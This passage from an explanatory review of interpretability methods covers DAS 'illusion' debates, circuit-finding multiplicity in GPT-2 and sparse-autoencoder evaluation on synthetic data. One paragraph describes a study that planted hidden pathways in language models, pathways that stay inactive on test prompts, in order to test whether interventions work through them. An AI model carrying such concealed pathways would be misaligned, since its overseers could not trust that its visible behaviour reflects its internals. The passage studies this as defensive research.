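Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop DAS, is an author of both papers.) Everyone agrees that $(0, 0, 1)$ is the right direction in the tiny network, but they find that removing its ignored part leaves only 20% of its effect, so the test would reject it too. Inputs naturally vary along directions that later weights partly ignore, which they consider a fact about geometry rather than an error. They add that patching along the MLP direction reversed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, too few to count as a discovery.

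The longer version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that an explanation is suspect if its effect disappears when a part that can't influence the output is removed. Wu and colleagues' counterexample shows that this isn't enough to reject a direction. The comparison with the whole activation is harder to dismiss, because if the MLP carried the information in GPT-2, copying its whole activation should have had some effect. The objection about low accuracy also applies less well to the recalled facts, which the patches did change. But the whole-activation comparison doesn't flag the suspicious direction in the tiny network, because both give the same output, 5.

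Later work has tried to measure how common the problem is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but that an intervention can activate. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had depended on them.

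DAS readily found the planted pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of its successes worked mainly through them, except when the pathway kept every neuron within its normal range. Checking whether the patched activations looked natural didn't help, because on this task they were closer to natural activations in the successes that used a planted pathway than in the genuine ones.

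A more useful check is to constrain activity in later layers. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later neuron during natural runs with the same answer, then repeated the intervention while holding every neuron within its range. If the answer loses its support, it depended on unusual activity. This test distinguished interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their ranges. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

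In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful ordinary patches and DAS interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. This suggests that ordinary interventions seldom work through unusually active neurons, but the test detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of activations was unusual. The test also covered only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss pathways through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens.

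### Why a learned direction can beat the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask in *Whose Effect Is It?* why a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the entire activation does. They prove that if a change in activations is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction.

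In the tiny network, where the sum is exact, the activations differ by $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$ and the output depends on them through $w = (0, 2, 1)$. Copying everything changes the output by $w \cdot \Delta = 4$. The largest change from any single direction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert \Delta\rVert + w \cdot \Delta\right) \approx 8.3$$

The rest of the activation would have changed the output by about −4.3. A training objective that always rewards a bigger effect will select that direction, although the network never produces a change of 8.3 between these inputs.

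Trained models behave similarly. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a DAS direction for the sentiment of a film review just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire review. Training the direction to match the real effect removed most of the excess across fourteen models. At one word in layer 10, patching the DAS direction produced 86% of the full effect, while patching the whole activation produced only 10%. Preventing the patch from changing the attention pattern removed 89% of the direction's effect. Liu and Chen's test could miss an effect like this.

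Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend measuring the effect of the whole activation at the same place, both alone and together with another part of the sentence, and reporting the learned effect divided by the larger of these two effects. If the whole activation has no effect there, the learned effect isn't evidence that the network uses that place. A ratio of 8 is a good reason to suspect the training objective, though even a ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the direction is right, as the tiny network shows.

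### One behaviour and thousands of circuits

Researchers also use interventions to find circuits, which are sets of connections between components that together produce a behaviour. A circuit analysis involves many choices, and papers usually report only one combination of them. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran thousands of combinations in August 2026 on GPT-2 small, using the same task of completing a sentence with the right name.

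The study varied the search objective, the method of ablation, the altered inputs, the measure of success, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random selection of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan in advance. One of the seven search objectives crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. Fixed code turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

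If a share $p_c$ of the circuits gives statement $c$, the chance that two of them give different statements is about

$$F = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

This flip rate was 0.73, and the maximum possible with the nine statements that occurred was 0.89. The most common statement (41%) was that a distributed circuit in the early layers produces the behaviour. The second most common (28%) was that a sparse circuit in the late layers produces it. Fixing any one choice helped little.

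| Choice held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Measure of success | 0.59 |
| Method of ablation | 0.70 |
| Search objective | 0.70 |
| Size threshold | 0.71 |
| Altered inputs | 0.71 |
| Wording of prompts | 0.72 |
| Random selection of prompts | 0.73 |

The 0.73 rate somewhat exaggerates the disagreement about where the behaviour happens, because a difference in size alone can make two circuits give different statements. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the rate fell to 0.27. But that includes circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which all gave the same statement, probably because they contain nearly every component. Among smaller circuits of equal size, the rate was 0.34 to 0.58. Random circuits of equal size disagreed more often overall (0.42 against 0.27), so the search results were not purely random.

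The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and two circuits were right on the same examples hardly more often than expected by chance, so they were not one mechanism described in different ways. Mahale's study covers one small model and one task, and the surviving circuits come disproportionately from one measure of success, which almost never rejected a circuit.

These analyses reached different conclusions even though they shared a network, a task and a software library, any of which could easily have introduced a common artefact that made them agree. Readers of a paper that reported only one combination could not have seen this disagreement. Someone who steers or ablates the legal latent should therefore try several defensible strengths, replacement values and measures, and report how many lead to the same conclusion. Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if at least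 a share $1 - \alpha$ of the combinations supports it. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, that threshold is 80%, and the most common statement reached only 41%.

### Artificial activations with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a trained network, so researchers can't check recovered features against them. They can instead generate artificial activations from features they choose and count how many of those features a method finds.

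Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features with random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE the same number of latents and set it to use 20 at a time. They scored each feature's recovery as the highest cosine similarity between its direction and any latent's.

When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found three of 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

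In the more realistic setting, the most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

The uneven frequencies partly explain how an SAE can miss so many features and still reconstruct the data. With this distribution, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity. Explained variance is therefore weak evidence of whether an SAE has found a rare feature, such as one for informal writing about law in a corpus that contains almost no such writing.

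### Whether the results transfer to trained networks

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) extends this kind of test to more than 16,000 features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. It treats the test as a minimum standard because SAEs assume that activations are sums of feature directions. SAEs that fail on data built that way can't be expected to succeed on real networks. *SynthSAEBench* also reports that SAEs' performance on its artificial data carries over to SAEs for real language models.

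The lower-bound argument works only if the artificial data are no harder than real activations in other ways. Korznikov and colleagues' features are quite crowded. If features have random directions and equal strength, the noise each active feature receives from the others is about 0.44 times its own strength with 20 active in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.26 times with 160 active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. The poor recovery rates are a serious warning about using explained variance as evidence, but they aren't estimates of how many real features SAEs miss.

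Success on synthetic data transfers to real networks even less reliably. TopK's near-perfect result came from data with independent, equally common features and an SAE of exactly the right size. A researcher worried about the court-heavy corpus should test the pipeline on synthetic data that has separate directions for law and formality, which occur together as often as they do in the corpus. If the pipeline still returns a single merged latent, finding one in the real network is no evidence that the network merges law and formality.

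Researchers can also build whole networks with known algorithms. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The compiled network follows the program exactly, but it differs from a trained network because most of its weights are zero and no features share dimensions. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore train new transformers to follow known circuits. During training, swapping an activation inside the circuit must change the output as swapping the corresponding step of the program would, and swapping one outside the circuit must leave the output unchanged.

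Gupta and colleagues' collection has 86 such networks, whose weights resemble those of ordinarily trained networks more closely than Tracr's do. In 11 test cases, a circuit-finding method also behaved more as it does on ordinary networks. Two circuit-finding methods performed clearly differently on the collection, though earlier comparisons had not separated them. These results are good evidence that findings transfer between small networks, but Gupta and colleagues note that each network performs one task and has too few features for superposition. The collection can therefore test circuit-finding methods, but it can't yet show whether an SAE draws the right boundaries between features in superposition.

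A compromise is to use a real network on a task researchers already understand. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, returned to GPT-2 small and the sentences with two names. For each property, such as the answer being "Mary", they subtracted the overall average activation from the average for sentences with that property. They used these supervised features as a standard for SAEs, and tested whether the reconstructed activations were enough for the task, whether deleting them destroyed performance, and whether editing the features changed one name without disturbing the rest.

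Some SAEs trained on sentences from the task allowed edits about as precise as those made with the supervised features. The test requires no artificial network, but its list of properties came from an earlier circuit analysis, so a mistake in that analysis would also affect the list. The test also takes considerable work for each new task.

### Evidence from weights and later layers

An SAE or a probe fitted to one layer may find features of the activations that the model doesn't use. The model's weights and the computation after that layer provide evidence that the activations alone can't, and some of this evidence requires no texts.

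The simplest check is to multiply a latent's decoder direction by the network's output weights, which shows the words the direction promotes. If the legal latent promotes "sue", "bail" and "evicted" along with "plaintiff", that would support interpreting it as a law feature, whereas "herein", "regarding" and "sincerely" would support formality. The check works best near the end of the network, because later layers can transform a direction from layer 12 before it reaches the output. In Yuan and Vlachos's case, raising the score of the word "contradiction" had much the same effect as their late-layer steering vector.

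Another approach starts from a later component that researchers already understand. In GPT-2, certain attention heads copy the chosen name to the output. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream would most affect where those heads attend, averaged over 2,000 sentences. Patching along that direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 111.5%. Because the direction was not trained to maximise this effect, it supports the direction that DAS found in the residual stream better than a second DAS run would.

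These checks remove different shared errors.

| Check | Shared error it removes | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Words promoted through the output weights | The mix of test texts, the explainer and the scorer | Changes made by later layers |
| Removing the part that the next weights ignore | Effects that depend on disconnected activity | It also rejects some correct directions |
| Gradient of a later component | The training objective of the SAE, probe or DAS | The mix of texts used for averaging |
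| Holding later neurons within their natural range | Success through unusually active neurons | Unusual combinations and attention |
| Copying the whole activation | Effects created by training the direction | Directions that match the whole effect by another route |

Only the first two can be done without test texts, and even they start from a direction learned from a corpus. If the court-heavy corpus produced a direction that mixes law and formality, the output weights will show that it promotes words of both kinds, but not whether the network also has a separate direction for each.

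The weights also reflect the network's training text. If that text led the network to merge law and formality, the weights would show a single feature for both. The feature's label would then have to change to something like "formal legal writing", but the merging wouldn't be a shared artefact, because the claim is about this network.
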